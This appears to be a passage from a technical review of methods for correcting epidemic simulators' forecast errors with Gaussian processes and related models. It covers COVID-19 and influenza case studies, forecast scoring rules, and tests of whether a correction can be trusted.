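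Su, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, show how a correction inside the simulator can fail when it is a neural network, which is more flexible than a Gaussian process on one rate. They trained a neural differential equation on the first fifth of a simulated epidemic. With data on susceptible, infected and recovered people, it predicted the rest accurately. When it had data on infections alone, it still fitted the infections, but its estimates of the other two groups drifted from the true values and the long-range forecast got worse.

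Penalising violations of the epidemic equations gave reasonable forecasts when immunity was permanent, but not when it could wane. In Su and colleagues' own method, the network sets only the rates of transmission, recovery and immunity loss, each within a fixed range, and ordinary epidemic equations produce the forecast from those rates. They report long-range errors 15% to 35% lower than with strong alternatives. A Gaussian process on a rate could use similar limits, and a small amplitude like the one used for New Zealand already makes extreme rates unlikely.

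### Choosing where to correct

Wilkinson, McKinley, Plank and their colleagues did not compare internal and output corrections on the same forecasts, so the practical advantage of an internal correction is uncertain.

An internal correction may have little advantage at short lead times, because an output correction can produce similar forecasts. In the city example, suppose the log correction continues along a straight line, so that the factor is 0.8 this week, 0.64 next week and so on. The output correction then gives a forecast of 787 cases for next week, compared with 790 from the rate correction. At four weeks the forecasts are 652 and 704, and at eight weeks 303 and 513. The gap widens because the uncorrected simulation keeps removing people from the susceptible group even though, according to the corrected forecast, they were never infected.

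An output correction is also quick to compute, and Thorat and Nayek consider it suitable when the simulator's equations are inaccessible. Errors in the correction don't affect the simulation, whereas errors in a rate compound as the simulation runs. For example, raising R in the city from 1.6 to 1.7 increases the eight-week forecast from 513 cases to 780.

The extra work of correcting the simulator internally is easiest to justify when the forecast depends heavily on the simulated state, as it does when predicting the timing of a peak or the effect of a policy. For example, to estimate the effect of closing schools next week, the simulation needs roughly the right number of infected people today. An output correction doesn't change that number, and one learned while schools were open may no longer apply once they close.

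## Results in epidemic forecasting

### COVID-19 deaths in US counties

In *Robust estimation of SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in US counties*, Li and Gu (2020) tested an output correction directly by forecasting COVID-19 deaths in 2,277 counties with and without it. Each county had at least two deaths by 20 September 2020.

Li and Gu's simulator divides a county's population into people who are susceptible, infectious, "resolving" (no longer infectious but not yet recovered), recovered or dead. People stay infectious for 5 days on average and take about 10 more to recover or die, and 0.66% of infections are fatal. Li and Gu took these values from earlier studies. They calculate a transmission rate for each day from confirmed cases, adjusted for the share of tests that are positive. They fit only two values to each county's deaths, the numbers of infectious and resolving people on the first day.

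To forecast, they extrapolate the transmission rate with one Gaussian process and model the error in cumulative deaths with another. The error process has mean zero and the covariance function

k(t, t′) = a² exp(−(|t − t′| / b)^1.9),

where b, the range, plays the part of a length-scale. An exponent of 2 would give the squared exponential. Li and Gu use 1.9 because the covariance matrix can become numerically impossible to invert with an exponent of 2. If b were 14 days, a single noise-free residual would keep 77% of its effect after 7 days and 12% after 21. They estimate the range and the relative size of the noise separately for each county and then treat them as known.

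The table gives the results for a single forecast origin, 20 September. Each row averages over all counties and every day of the forecast period, so "21 days" covers lead times from 1 to 21 days. Errors and widths are in deaths.

| Period and method | Root mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, simulator + Gaussian process | 3.04 | 95.1% | 23.1 |
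| 7 days, simulator alone | 4.12 | – | – |
| 7 days, Gaussian process alone | 3.18 | 91.3% | 4.8 |
| 21 days, simulator + Gaussian process | 6.81 | 93.5% | 28.4 |
| 21 days, simulator alone | 7.79 | – | – |
| 21 days, Gaussian process alone | 7.20 | 92.1% | 11.7 |

The corrected forecast had an error 26% lower than the simulator's over 7 days and 13% lower over 21, as one would expect from a correction that fades. But a Gaussian process fitted directly to the death counts, with a constant mean and no epidemic model, had errors only about 5% larger than the corrected forecast's. Giving it a straight-line trend made it much worse, with an error of 11.93 over 21 days.

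Some of the improvement over the simulator may come from averaging rather than from the error correction. The full method averages over 500 simulated futures for confirmed cases and transmission, whereas Li and Gu describe the simulator-only forecast as a single projection from the fitted model. Testing a version with the 500 futures but no correction would have separated the two effects.

The coverage looks excellent, but the intervals are surprisingly wide. A normal 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. If each county's interval matched the typical size of its errors, the average width over 7 days could be at most 3.92 × 3.04 = 11.9 deaths. The actual average was almost twice that. The intervals were therefore probably far too wide in some counties and too narrow in others, which averaged out to about 95% coverage.

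Forecasting cumulative deaths also makes some results look better than they are. Li and Gu report a correlation above 0.999 between forecast and observed totals, but most of those deaths had already happened by the forecast origin. A forecast of no further deaths would probably score nearly as well on this measure.

A fading correction also suits cumulative counts badly. Suppose a county has recorded 100 deaths and the simulator gives 95, so the residual is 5. If the simulator projects a total of 98 three weeks later and only 12% of the correction remains by then, the corrected forecast is 98.6, fewer than the 100 already recorded. Correcting daily deaths and adding them up would avoid this, because the 5 deaths the simulator missed would stay in the total.

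Li and Gu reduce the problem by making the simulator fit the latest deaths especially closely. In their fitting criterion, a squared error on the last day counts 121 times as much as one ten days earlier. The latest residuals are therefore small by design, which worsens the usual drawback of training on fitted residuals.

In the journal version, Li and Gu (2021) added a harder test, forecasting deaths from 1 December 2020, just before the winter wave, in the ten largest counties in each of Florida and California. They judged the 21-day forecasts reasonably accurate in all 20 counties. The 90-day forecasts predicted the rapid rise in most counties but were too low in a few. The correction has usually faded by 90 days. Li and Gu did not compare the accuracy of these forecasts with and without the correction.

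### Influenza errors that recur every winter

Forecasters of seasonal influenza can use model errors from many earlier outbreaks, which forecasters in the first year of COVID-19 did not have. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (Osthus, Gattiker and colleagues, 2017) used 16 seasons of national data from 1998 to 2015, excluding the two seasons affected by the 2009 pandemic. The data give the weekly percentage of visits to healthcare providers for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Each season has 35 weeks, starting in early October.

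The simulator is the standard susceptible-infectious-recovered (SIR) model, in which the infectious share rises to one peak and then falls. The real percentage dropped between weeks 13 and 14, around the end of December, in all 16 seasons, and in many of them it then rose again to a later peak. Nobody knows exactly why, though one suggestion is that contact between people changes over the holidays. An SIR curve cannot produce this dip, so even the best-fitting curve tends to be too low in week 13 and too high in week 15.

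Osthus and colleagues give the discrepancy two parts. If p is the underlying share of visits for influenza-like illness and I is the simulator's infectious share, then for season j and week t

logit p(j, t) = logit I(j, t) + m(t) + v(j, t),

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). The term m is the same in every season, so it can learn the holiday dip. The term v is specific to one season. The observed percentage varies around p with a noise level that they fix in advance, because the data contain little information about it.

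Both terms are random walks that run backwards from the last week, T = 35:

m(t) = m(t + 1) + normal step, with variance s²

v(j, t) = α v(j, t + 1) + normal step, with α between 0 and 1.

These are Gaussian processes under another name, because sums of normal steps are jointly normal. If m(T) has variance s_T², the covariance between two weeks is

cov(m(t), m(t′)) = s_T² + s² (T − max(t, t′)).

This is the earlier random-walk covariance function, with time counted from the end of the season instead of the start, plus a constant for the uncertain end point. The season-specific term corresponds to the exponential covariance function. With α at 0.9, the value favoured by the prior, the correlation falls by 10% per week, equivalent to a length-scale of 9.5 weeks.

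Running the walks backwards matters because influenza is much easier to predict in May than in January. Suppose we know a random walk's value in week 15, and its steps have variance s². If we know no later value, its variance is 10s² in week 25 and 19s² in week 34. If we also know its value in week 35, the variance falls to 5s² in week 25 and 0.95s² in week 34. The uncertainty is then greatest midway between the two known weeks and shrinks towards each of them.

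Osthus and colleagues set v(j, T) to −logit I(j, T), which cancels the simulator's contribution in the last week of the season, week 35. The forecast for that week then depends only on m(T), and in the 2015 season it stayed close to 1.0% of visits however the epidemic had developed. At long lead times, the forecast therefore returns to the average of past seasons rather than to the simulator's output.

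The team left out each season in turn, trained the model on the others, and forecast the rest of the omitted season from every week between 3 and 30. This gave 8,064 forecasts.

| Forecasts | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| All | 89.4% |
| One week ahead | 96.4% |
| Seven weeks ahead | 84.3% |
| Forecasts of week 20 | 73.2% |
| 1999 season | 55.6% |
| All except 1998, 1999 and 2003 | 94.6% |

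Week 20 is hard because some seasons are still rising then and others have been falling for weeks. The 1998, 1999 and 2003 seasons differed most from the average of the others. Leaving them out brings the coverage close to 95%, but a forecaster can't know in advance which seasons will be unusual. Forecasts for the early seasons also benefited from later data. For 1999, 14 of the 15 seasons used to train the model had not yet happened. Osthus and colleagues consider the model unsuitable for pandemics, which may not resemble earlier winters.

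They also compared it with the 14 models in the 2015–16 forecasting challenge run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), using the data as it stood in each week of that season. The seven targets were the start of the season, the week and height of its peak, and the percentage one to four weeks ahead. Their model had the best overall average score, ranking first on four targets and no lower than fourth on the others.

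The model's worst forecast relied on data that were later revised. According to the figures published in week 13, the season had started in week 11, so the model gave that week a probability of one. The next week's revision moved the week 11 figure below the threshold, and the season actually started in week 16. The model had no term for revisions to the data.

The ranking shows that a model with a discrepancy term can forecast very well, but Osthus and colleagues did not score the SIR model without the term, so we can't tell from the ranking how much it contributed. Their simulator also benefited from parameter priors that came from fits to the other seasons.

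### Influenza hospital admissions with and without the discrepancy

Wadsworth and Niemi (2024), in *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy*, ran the missing comparison. They forecast influenza-like illness first and then use it to forecast hospital admissions. For the illness forecasts they try two curves. One is the SIR model. The other is a lopsided bell curve,

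f(w) = λ + η exp(−(w − μ)² / 2σ²),

where μ is the week of the peak, λ is the level outside the season, η is the height above that level, and σ takes one value before the peak and another after it. The bell curve describes the shape of a season without any mechanism of transmission.

They can add a discrepancy like that of Osthus and colleagues to either curve, with one backward random walk shared by all seasons and another for the season they are forecasting. The shared walk must sum to zero over the year, and the current season's walk must end at zero. Without these constraints, the discrepancy can fit variation that the curve should explain, and vice versa. The bell curve's off-season level λ was particularly hard to estimate. A tight prior, centred on the average of earlier fits, made sampling easier and improved the forecasts.

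The admissions model is a regression on the illness percentage, its square and the previous week's admissions. Wadsworth and Niemi fit it separately from the illness model and feed it simulated illness forecasts, so the uncertainty in those forecasts carries over. They also tried fitting the two models jointly, but this could take many hours, rarely converged even after 55,000 iterations, and generally gave worse forecasts. This is useful evidence for modular fitting from a real forecasting problem, although the two modules are illness and admissions, and the curve and its discrepancy are still fitted together.

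The simulation study used real illness data from 12 seasons (2010 to 2022, excluding 2020) to simulate hospital admissions 500 times. It left out each season in turn and made forecasts one to four weeks ahead from five dates. Here, week 1 is the first week of August, so the holiday peak falls in week 22. The study compared the forecasts with those from ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models, and from a random walk with drift, using the weighted interval score, where lower is better.

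Adding the discrepancy improved both curves. The bell curve with a discrepancy scored best on almost every forecast date, and its advantage was especially clear in week 20, when the forecasts included the holiday peak. Its intervals also came closest to their stated coverage, though every model's intervals were too narrow.

However, even with a discrepancy correction, the SIR model scored worse than the uncorrected bell curve. For forecasts made from a few dates, it also scored worse than the random walk and ARIMA.

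The 500 repetitions make these results look more certain than they are. They average out random variation in the simulated admissions, but every repetition uses the same 12 seasons of illness. The repetitions therefore test the discrepancy term on the same 60 combinations of season and forecast date, and the five dates within a season are not independent.

Wadsworth and Niemi then forecast real admissions in the 2023–24 season for the US states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. They compared their forecasts with those of 20 models from FluSight, the CDC's current forecasting competition. For the relative score in the table, they divided the average score of the bell curve with discrepancy by the other model's average score, using only the forecasts that both made. A value below 1 means the bell curve did better.

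| Model | Relative score, admissions | Relative score, log admissions |
|---|---|---|
| SIR with discrepancy | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| FluSight baseline | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| PSI-PROF | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| INFLAenza | 0.77 | 1.07 |

INFLAenza was the only individual model to beat the bell curve, and only on the logarithmic scale. FluSight's ensembles, which combine many teams' forecasts, did better than every individual model.

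Every version in this comparison includes a discrepancy, but another analysis of the same season also covers versions without one. Its 24 versions also differ in the illness curve, the regression and the distribution of its errors. Adding the discrepancy improved the log-scale score, averaged over all places and weeks, in 11 of the 12 matched pairs and made no difference in the other. The improvement was 3% to 10% for SIR but at most about 2% for the bell curve. This makes sense, because the bell curve is more flexible and leaves less to correct.

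Although adding the discrepancy improved forecasts on average, it did not always help SIR in the national forecasts. With the bell curve, most of the benefit appeared from around the holiday week onwards. Wadsworth and Niemi warn against assuming that the results will hold for other seasons. Another reason for caution is that SIR did better than the bell curve in the analysis of 24 versions but worse in the FluSight comparison. The tighter prior on λ may explain the change.

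### Combining forecasts in the UK

During the first COVID-19 wave, the UK government's advisers had forecasts from several modelling groups. Bowman, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification for epidemiological forecasts of COVID-19 through combinations of model predictions*, studied how to combine them. In a revised version with the same title, Silk, Bowman and colleagues (2020) explain that the models differed in method and in their assumptions about the disease and the population.

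The June 2020 version does not test a Gaussian process correction for growth errors or weekly cycles. It suggests using Gaussian processes only to emulate slow simulators, whose forecasts could then be combined. But it does test other methods, two of which correct errors as well as combine forecasts.

Stacking mixes the models' forecast distributions with weights that sum to one. If every model's forecast is too high, the mixture is too high as well. Quantile regression averaging instead takes a weighted sum of the models' quantiles, and the weights don't have to sum to one. If every model forecast 160 patients when 140 was right, weights that sum to 0.875 would remove the error. Ensemble model output statistics, a method from weather forecasting, centers a normal distribution on a similar weighted sum of the models' medians. In effect, both methods multiply the forecasts by a constant correction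 learned from recent errors.

Bowman and colleagues forecast four quantities up to 14 days ahead in 11 UK nations and regions. The table gives average interval scores (lower is better) for forecasts from early May 2020.

| Method | Daily deaths | New hospital patients | Hospital beds occupied | Intensive care beds occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression averaging | 49 | 85 | 630 | 106 |
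| Ensemble model output statistics | 54 | 74 | 1,183 | 126 |
| Stacking, weights from past scores | 50 | 109 | 488 | 190 |
| Stacking, equal weights | 58 | 119 | 541 | 192 |

The regression methods did much better than stacking for new patients and intensive care. They helped most where all the models erred in the same direction, as happened with intensive care beds in Scotland. Bowman and colleagues add that correcting such errors is only desirable if the data are right. If hospitals under-report, a method that removes the difference between forecasts and reports will reproduce the under-reporting.

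For occupied hospital beds, the regression methods did worse than weighting the forecasts equally, in one case by a factor of more than two. Their largest failures occurred when a modelling group changed its model, so that the new forecasts were no longer consistent with the old ones. A Gaussian process correction has the same weakness. If a simulator's forecasts were 20 admissions too high and its developers fix the fault, a correction trained on the old errors makes the new forecast almost 20 too low.

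The team shifted each model's new forecast to start where the old one had been, so that the learned weights would apply again. On forecasts delivered on 18 May, this cut the score from 116 to 67 for new patients and from 103 to 54 for intensive care, but raised it from 49 to 58 for deaths. Running hindcasts with the new version would be cleaner. Bowman and colleagues recommend this for stacking, though they note that changes in control measures can make it difficult.

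*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* describes an experimental Gaussian process model that forecasts growth directly rather than correcting a simulator. It was one member of an ensemble for COVID-19. Around December, as pressure on hospitals neared its peak, including the model worsened the score of smaller ensembles by up to 50%. Later in the season it did better than average. The model can behave oddly when growth is close to zero, as it is at a peak. A Gaussian process fitted to a simulator's growth errors would also have to forecast through such turning points.

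### Neural networks as the error model

A neural network can replace the Gaussian process. DeepGLEAM, a hybrid model from 2021, uses one to correct the COVID-19 death forecasts of GLEAM, a simulator of how epidemics spread between places. A network can learn complicated patterns across many places at once, but it has far more parameters to estimate than a Gaussian process, so a few dozen weekly residuals from one city would not be enough to train it.

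In the 2023–24 FluSight results in Wadsworth and Niemi's paper, two entries have GLEAM in their names, and one also has "AI", which suggests that it added machine learning to the simulator. On log admissions, the bell curve's relative score was 0.95 against the ordinary GLEAM entry and 0.83 against the AI entry, so the AI entry was further behind. This is weak evidence against neural corrections, because the AI entry covered only 74% of the forecasts, compared with 98% for the other, and the two may have differed in other ways besides the network.

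### Gains from correction and gains from pooling

Li and Gu's results come closest to measuring what a Gaussian process can do with one outbreak's own errors, because the correction for each county uses only that county's residuals. The 26% and 13% reductions in error therefore don't come from pooling errors across places, although part of them may come from the 500 simulated futures.

The influenza gains around the holidays must come mostly from pooling seasons. In week 20, the current season's residuals contain no trace of a peak in week 22, so a correction trained on them alone would extend the recent error. Suppose the holiday residual averages 0.15 on the logit scale and varies between seasons with a standard deviation of 0.10. A forecast with no holiday correction has a typical error of √(0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.18. Subtracting the average of 11 earlier seasons reduces this to √(0.10² +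 0.10²/11) = 0.10. A simple average for each week of the year would achieve this too. The random walk also smooths that average between neighbouring weeks, which helps when there are few seasons.

Outside the holidays, it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the shared discrepancy and how much from the season-specific one, because Wadsworth and Niemi always include both. Scoring the SIR model with each term alone would show how much improvement a forecaster could expect in a new epidemic, where only the season-specific term is available.

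None of the influenza corrections pools errors across places. Wadsworth and Niemi fit each state separately, partly because FluSight gave teams only a few hours between the data release and the deadline. They suggest sharing information between neighbouring states as a next step, and INFLAenza, the one model that beat theirs on the logarithmic scale, is spatial. A new disease has no past seasons, so the only errors covering a complete wave may come from places that the epidemic reached earlier.

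## Testing whether a correction can be trusted

A correction that improved one simulator's forecasts may not improve another's in a different outbreak. The team running the second simulator can test this by replaying its own past forecasts with the correction applied.

### A rolling test

1. Choose a series of past forecast origins, such as every Monday of the last year, and recover the data as they stood on each date.

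2. At each origin, refit everything that the team would have refitted on the day, including the calibration parameters, the covariance settings and any weekday factors.

3. Make four forecasts: from the corrected simulator, the uncorrected simulator, a persistence forecast and a purely statistical model.

4. Score all four against the final counts, separately for each lead time.

Later data can easily enter step 2 by accident. If a team picks the covariance function that scored best over the whole year, every forecast depends on data from the whole year. The team should make such choices using only the earlier forecast origins and keep the last few months for a final test.

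The persistence forecast assumes no change. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* describes the version that the CDC's forecasting hubs use, in which the median at every lead time is the latest count. The spread comes from past weekly changes, with rises and falls of the same size treated as equally likely. The statistical model could be an autoregressive model or a Gaussian process fitted directly to the logarithms of the counts. Comparing the corrected simulator with the uncorrected one measures the value of the correction, while comparing the corrected simulator with the statistical model measures the value of the simulator.

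*Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) used a similar design in real time. It scored a base model of hospital admissions alongside a modified version, with a naive forecast and an ensemble for reference.

Simple baselines are often hard to beat. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the COVID-19 case models listed by the CDC did worse than a forecast of no change, and one-third did worse than a straight-line trend. *Mind the Baseline* compared ten kinds of baseline on COVID-19 and influenza forecasts and found that the choice of baseline strongly affects how good a model looks. The team should therefore choose its baselines before it sees any scores.

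All four forecasts must also cover the same dates. Scores tend to be lower, meaning better, when there are few cases, so a model with no forecasts for the winter wave would look better than it was. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* avoids this by comparing each pair of forecasts only on the dates they share.

### Coverage and scoring rules

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a forecast interval. Coverage alone cannot rank forecasts, because an interval from zero to a million admissions would contain every observation but be useless. A scoring rule must also reward narrow intervals.

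Take an interval from l to u that should contain a share 1 − α of the observations. If the observation is y, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) max(y − u, 0).

The first term is the width of the interval. The other two penalise an observation below or above it. The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½).

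Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that this score splits into a part for the width of the forecast interval and penalties for forecasting too high or too low. The split shows whether a correction improved the score through a better central forecast or just through a better width.

In the admissions example, the corrected forecast has a median of 137 and an 80% interval from 115 to 159. The uncorrected forecast has a median of 150 and, with the same amplitude and noise, an 80% interval from 121 to 179. Suppose the hospitals count 110 admissions. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 points for each admission by which the count falls outside the interval.

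| Forecast | Width | Penalty | Interval score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 44 | 50 | 94 | (13.5 + 9.4) / 1.5 = 15.3 |
| Uncorrected | 58 | 110 | 168 | (20 + 16.8) / 1.5 = 24.5 |

Lower is better, so the correction wins this week. If the hospitals had counted 165, it would have lost, with 16.3 against 8.9.

Forecasters normally use more than one interval. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), for example, uses 11, with stated coverage from 10% to 98%. As the number of evenly spaced levels grows, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score,

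CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no greater than z, and 1{z ≥ y} is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For the two normal forecasts above and a count of 110, the CRPS is 18.3 with the correction and 28.0 without.

### How little a year of forecasts proves

Suppose a team has 52 independent forecasts whose 90% intervals have a true coverage of exactly 90%. The standard error of the observed coverage is then √(0.9 × 0.1 / 52), or about 4 percentage points, so an observed coverage anywhere from about 82% to 98% would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 independent forecasts, or more than 17 years of weekly ones.

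Overlapping forecasts make the standard error larger because their errors are not independent. If four-week forecasts are issued every week and their misses have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at gaps of one, two and three weeks, the standard error is about 8 points, roughly what 13 independent forecasts would give. Adding regions reduces the standard error less than it would if the regions were independent, because the same wave often reaches all of them.

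The same caution applies to differences in score. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021) compare COVID-19 forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in score by a standard error that allows for correlation between forecasts. Suppose a correction lowers the weekly score by 1.5 on average, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 8. With 52 independent weeks, the standard error is 1.1, so the improvement is 1.4 standard errors from zero. With the correlations above, the improvement is 0.7 standard errors from zero. A year of data would therefore not be enough to establish that the correction helps, although it may well do so.

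### Mechanistic and statistical forecasts in six states

Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, tested five models in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. Every Sunday for 51 weeks from March 2020, they fitted each model to the previous two months of daily cases and forecast the next two weeks. They summed the daily forecasts by week and calculated the CRPS on a log scale.

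Two of the models, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, were mechanistic. They compute new infections from earlier ones and a reproduction number that changes over time. The three statistical models were a seasonal autoregressive model (SARIMA), the forecasting package Prophet, and a Gaussian process fitted to log cases. The Gaussian process combined a slow trend, short-term variation with a length-scale of 7 days, and a weekly cycle.

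The Gaussian process had the best average score at both lead times and in all six states, although its advantage over SARIMA and EpiEstim at two weeks was not statistically significant. It did particularly well when cases were falling, because it anticipated peaks and declines sooner, but it also tended to forecast too few cases. Both results may partly reflect its zero mean, which pulls forecasts of log cases towards a fixed level. Its intervals and those of EpiNow2 had good coverage, while those of the other three were too narrow.

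The statistical models were also better overall at predicting weekly rises of more than 25%, where one might expect knowledge of transmission to help. In two-week-ahead forecasts for Arizona, the paper's example, most models overestimated the January 2021 peak and failed to predict the decline that followed.

In Banholzer and colleagues' comparison, the best version of EpiNow2 already used a Gaussian process for its reproduction number, much like the rate corrections placed inside a simulator, but it still scored worse than the Gaussian process on cases alone. They did not test a simulator with an output correction. For forecasts one or two weeks ahead, a team should therefore not assume that its simulator is worth correcting. Beating the uncorrected simulator is not enough if a statistical model that takes an afternoon to build does equally well. Similarly, in Li and Gu's county forecasts,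 the corrected simulator was only slightly more accurate than a Gaussian process without a simulator.

The argument for using the simulator is stronger at longer lead times, when the number of people still susceptible starts to matter, and for questions about vaccination or a new variant. The six-state test covered neither longer lead times nor those questions. It also used case data as revised by January 2022, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

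A yearly average score can hide large changes in which model does best. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, each of the 14 models was the best on some occasions and the worst on others. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* found no obvious way to predict which model would do best in a given period. A team should therefore also compare scores separately for periods when cases are rising, peaking and falling, and should not switch methods because of one good month.

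### Checking residuals before and after correction

Scores show whether a correction helped, and residuals can help explain why. Before fitting a correction, the team should plot the residuals against date, lead time, weekday and the simulator's output to look for patterns. With 52 weekly residuals, a correlation of up to about 0.28 in either direction between consecutive weeks could be due to chance.

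After correction, the team can divide each one-week forecast error by its predicted standard deviation. These standardised errors should average zero, have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated. If their variance is 2, the forecast intervals need to be about 40% wider. If consecutive errors still have the same sign, the correction is probably reacting too slowly. If their signs alternate, it may be reacting to noise.

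The errors can pass these checks and still have a pattern in their sizes. Zheng (2026), in *Residual Model Criticism for Fitted SDE Implementations*, developed a test for this in stochastic differential equations, which are equations of change with random noise. The method simulates thousands of paths from the fitted model and processes each one exactly like the real data. It then compares several features of the real residuals with those of the simulated ones:

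- their average;
- the largest excursion of their running total;
- their average square;
- the largest excursion of the running total of their squares, after subtracting 1 from each;
- the correlation between neighbouring squares.

Zheng applied this to an epidemic simulator with a neural network in its infection rate. In Czechia, nine weekly residuals averaged 0.003, and their mean square was well within the simulated range. But the correlation between neighbouring squares was 0.65, above the simulated 95% range of −0.59 to 0.54, so large errors tended to occur in consecutive weeks. In Finland, all nine reports were below the model's central prediction.

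A Gaussian process for the discrepancy could learn Finland's steady error and subtract it. It could do little about Czechia's errors because they had no consistent direction. For Czechia, the forecaster would need an interval that widens after a large error.

The evidence for both patterns is weak. The overall p-value was 0.016 for Czechia and 0.068 for Finland, but scaling the features differently changed these to 0.100 and 0.027. Zheng had also already examined the data and calls the analysis exploratory. In a separate comparison, a simple model based on recent weekly growth predicted the next report better than the neural simulator did.

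A model with the right equations can also fail a residual check because its parameters are poorly estimated. In one of Zheng's experiments, a test at the 5% level rejected such a model 73% of the time when the fit used only 64 observations of the infectious share. Adding the matching observations of the susceptible share reduced the rejection rate to the expected 5%. A team that sees a pattern in its residuals should therefore try better calibration data before concluding that the simulator lacks a mechanism.

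### Tolerance bounds

Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2005), in *A Framework for Validation of Computer Models*, argue for asking how far a simulator's prediction is likely to be from the truth, and whether that is close enough for the intended use, rather than whether the simulator is valid. They express the likely error as a tolerance bound. For instance, a prediction of 5.17 ± 0.44 means that the true value has a stated probability, such as 90%, of being within 0.44 of 5.17. At other inputs the same simulator might give 6.28 ± 1.6, which could be accurate enough for some decisions but not others.

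The framework has six steps:

1. List the simulator's inputs, with their uncertainties and likely importance.

2. Decide which outputs matter and over what range of conditions.

3. Collect simulator runs and real observations.

4. Build an emulator if the simulator is slow.

5. Estimate the parameters, the discrepancy and the tolerance bounds.

6. Use the results to improve the simulator and plan the next round of tests.

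In step 2, an epidemic forecaster might decide in advance that two-week forecasts of admissions must be within 20% of the actual count nine times out of ten. This makes it harder to choose a target afterwards that the forecasts already meet.

Bayarri and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented chemical reaction in which 1.5 of the original 5 units of a substance never react. In the simulator, all of the substance eventually reacts. They fitted the model to three noisy measurements at each of ten times. At time 1, the simulator predicted a concentration of 1.43 and the corrected prediction was 2.06, compared with a true value of 2.14.

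The target lay between measured times, a situation that suits a correction. Bayarri and colleagues warn that a learned correction may have limited use in new situations without strong assumptions about how the error extrapolates. The corrected predictions for the simple machine at high effort had the same weakness.

The formulas also show why a correction needs a test on later data. Under the fitted model, the corrected prediction's expected squared error is always smaller than the uncorrected one's, by the square of the estimated correction. In the admissions example, the expected squared error for the underlying level is 195 with the correction and 195 + 12.8² = 359 without it. The calculated error is smaller with the correction even if the past errors have no bearing on next week's.

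### When the pattern of errors changes

**A new variant or policy.** Suppose a new variant raises an epidemic's growth rate by 0.1 per day from today. In seven days there will be twice as many cases as there would have been without it. The correction was trained on residuals from before the variant, so even if its forecasts were perfect until now, its forecast for that day will be half the true number. A sudden restriction would instead make the forecast too high.

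If a government stops offering free tests and the reported share of infections halves, the log residual drops by 0.69 at once. With the weight of 0.64 from the admissions example, the correction offsets only 0.44 of this drop, so the next forecast of reported cases is still 28% too high. With a smooth covariance function, the correction could instead project the drop forward as a continuing decline. If the forecaster knows the size of the change, it is better to put it into the simulator's reporting rate.

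A correction learned from an old version of the simulator can fail after an update, as happened with the UK's combined forecasts. The team then has to rerun the hindcasts with the new version and refit the correction.

Under the squared exponential covariance function, the correction fades as lead time grows. A single residual, even without noise, removes at most 37% of the discrepancy's variance at a lead time of one length-scale, and at most 2% at two. A linear correction doesn't fade, but to use one the team would need evidence from archived forecasts at the lead time in question.

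### What the data could reveal about England's Omicron wave

A correction can also fail because the residuals give no warning. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (Keeling and Dyson, 2024) refitted an age-structured simulator every five days from 7 December 2021 to 16 January 2022. One version gave the new Omicron variant a higher transmission rate but otherwise kept the values for Delta, the variant it replaced. From late December, a fuller version also estimated Omicron's infectious period, its risk of hospital admission and its ability to escape immunity.

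| Data up to | What the fits could show |
|---|---|
| Early December | Omicron's daily growth rate was about 0.4 higher than Delta's, but its severity was unclear |
| 22 December | The projected peak began to come down |
| 6 January | Admissions were noticeably below the projections with Delta's values |
| 11 January | The risk of admission was lower, and most projections from the fuller version captured the peak |
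| 16 January | All projections from the fuller version captured the peak |

With data up to mid-December, the first version projected a peak of more than 20,000 admissions a day, far above the actual peak, even though it matched the admissions data until early January. An output correction trained on those residuals would have been close to zero throughout December and left the projected peak almost unchanged. The small residuals showed that the simulator had the growth rate right, but the peak also depended on quantities that had not yet affected admissions.

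The first sign of trouble came from other data, the share of positive tests that were probably Omicron. It showed that Omicron's growth advantage over Delta had roughly halved around 13 December in all seven regions of England. Keeling and Dyson think people changed their behaviour, although they cannot identify the cause. Without that change, even their final estimates for Omicron would have led to a peak of around 27,000 admissions a day.

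Forecasters at the time had less data than this reconstruction uses, because the Christmas holidays interrupted reporting from 18 December to 5 January. More data of the same kind might not have helped much. Keeling and Dyson also fitted a simple epidemic model to artificial outbreaks generated by a stochastic version of the same model. Early in the outbreak they could estimate only the growth rate reliably. The other parameters became clear only near the peak, and a Gaussian process cannot supply information that is missing from the observations.

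### Why a correction does not carry over to another policy

Governments often ask what would happen under a different policy. Suppose a simulator uses a weekly reproduction number of 1.5, but people have voluntarily cut their contacts by a fifth, so the true number is 1.2. Over four weeks, the simulator projects that infections will grow by a factor of 5.1, but they grow by a factor of 2.1. The correction learns to multiply the simulator's four-week forecasts by 0.41.

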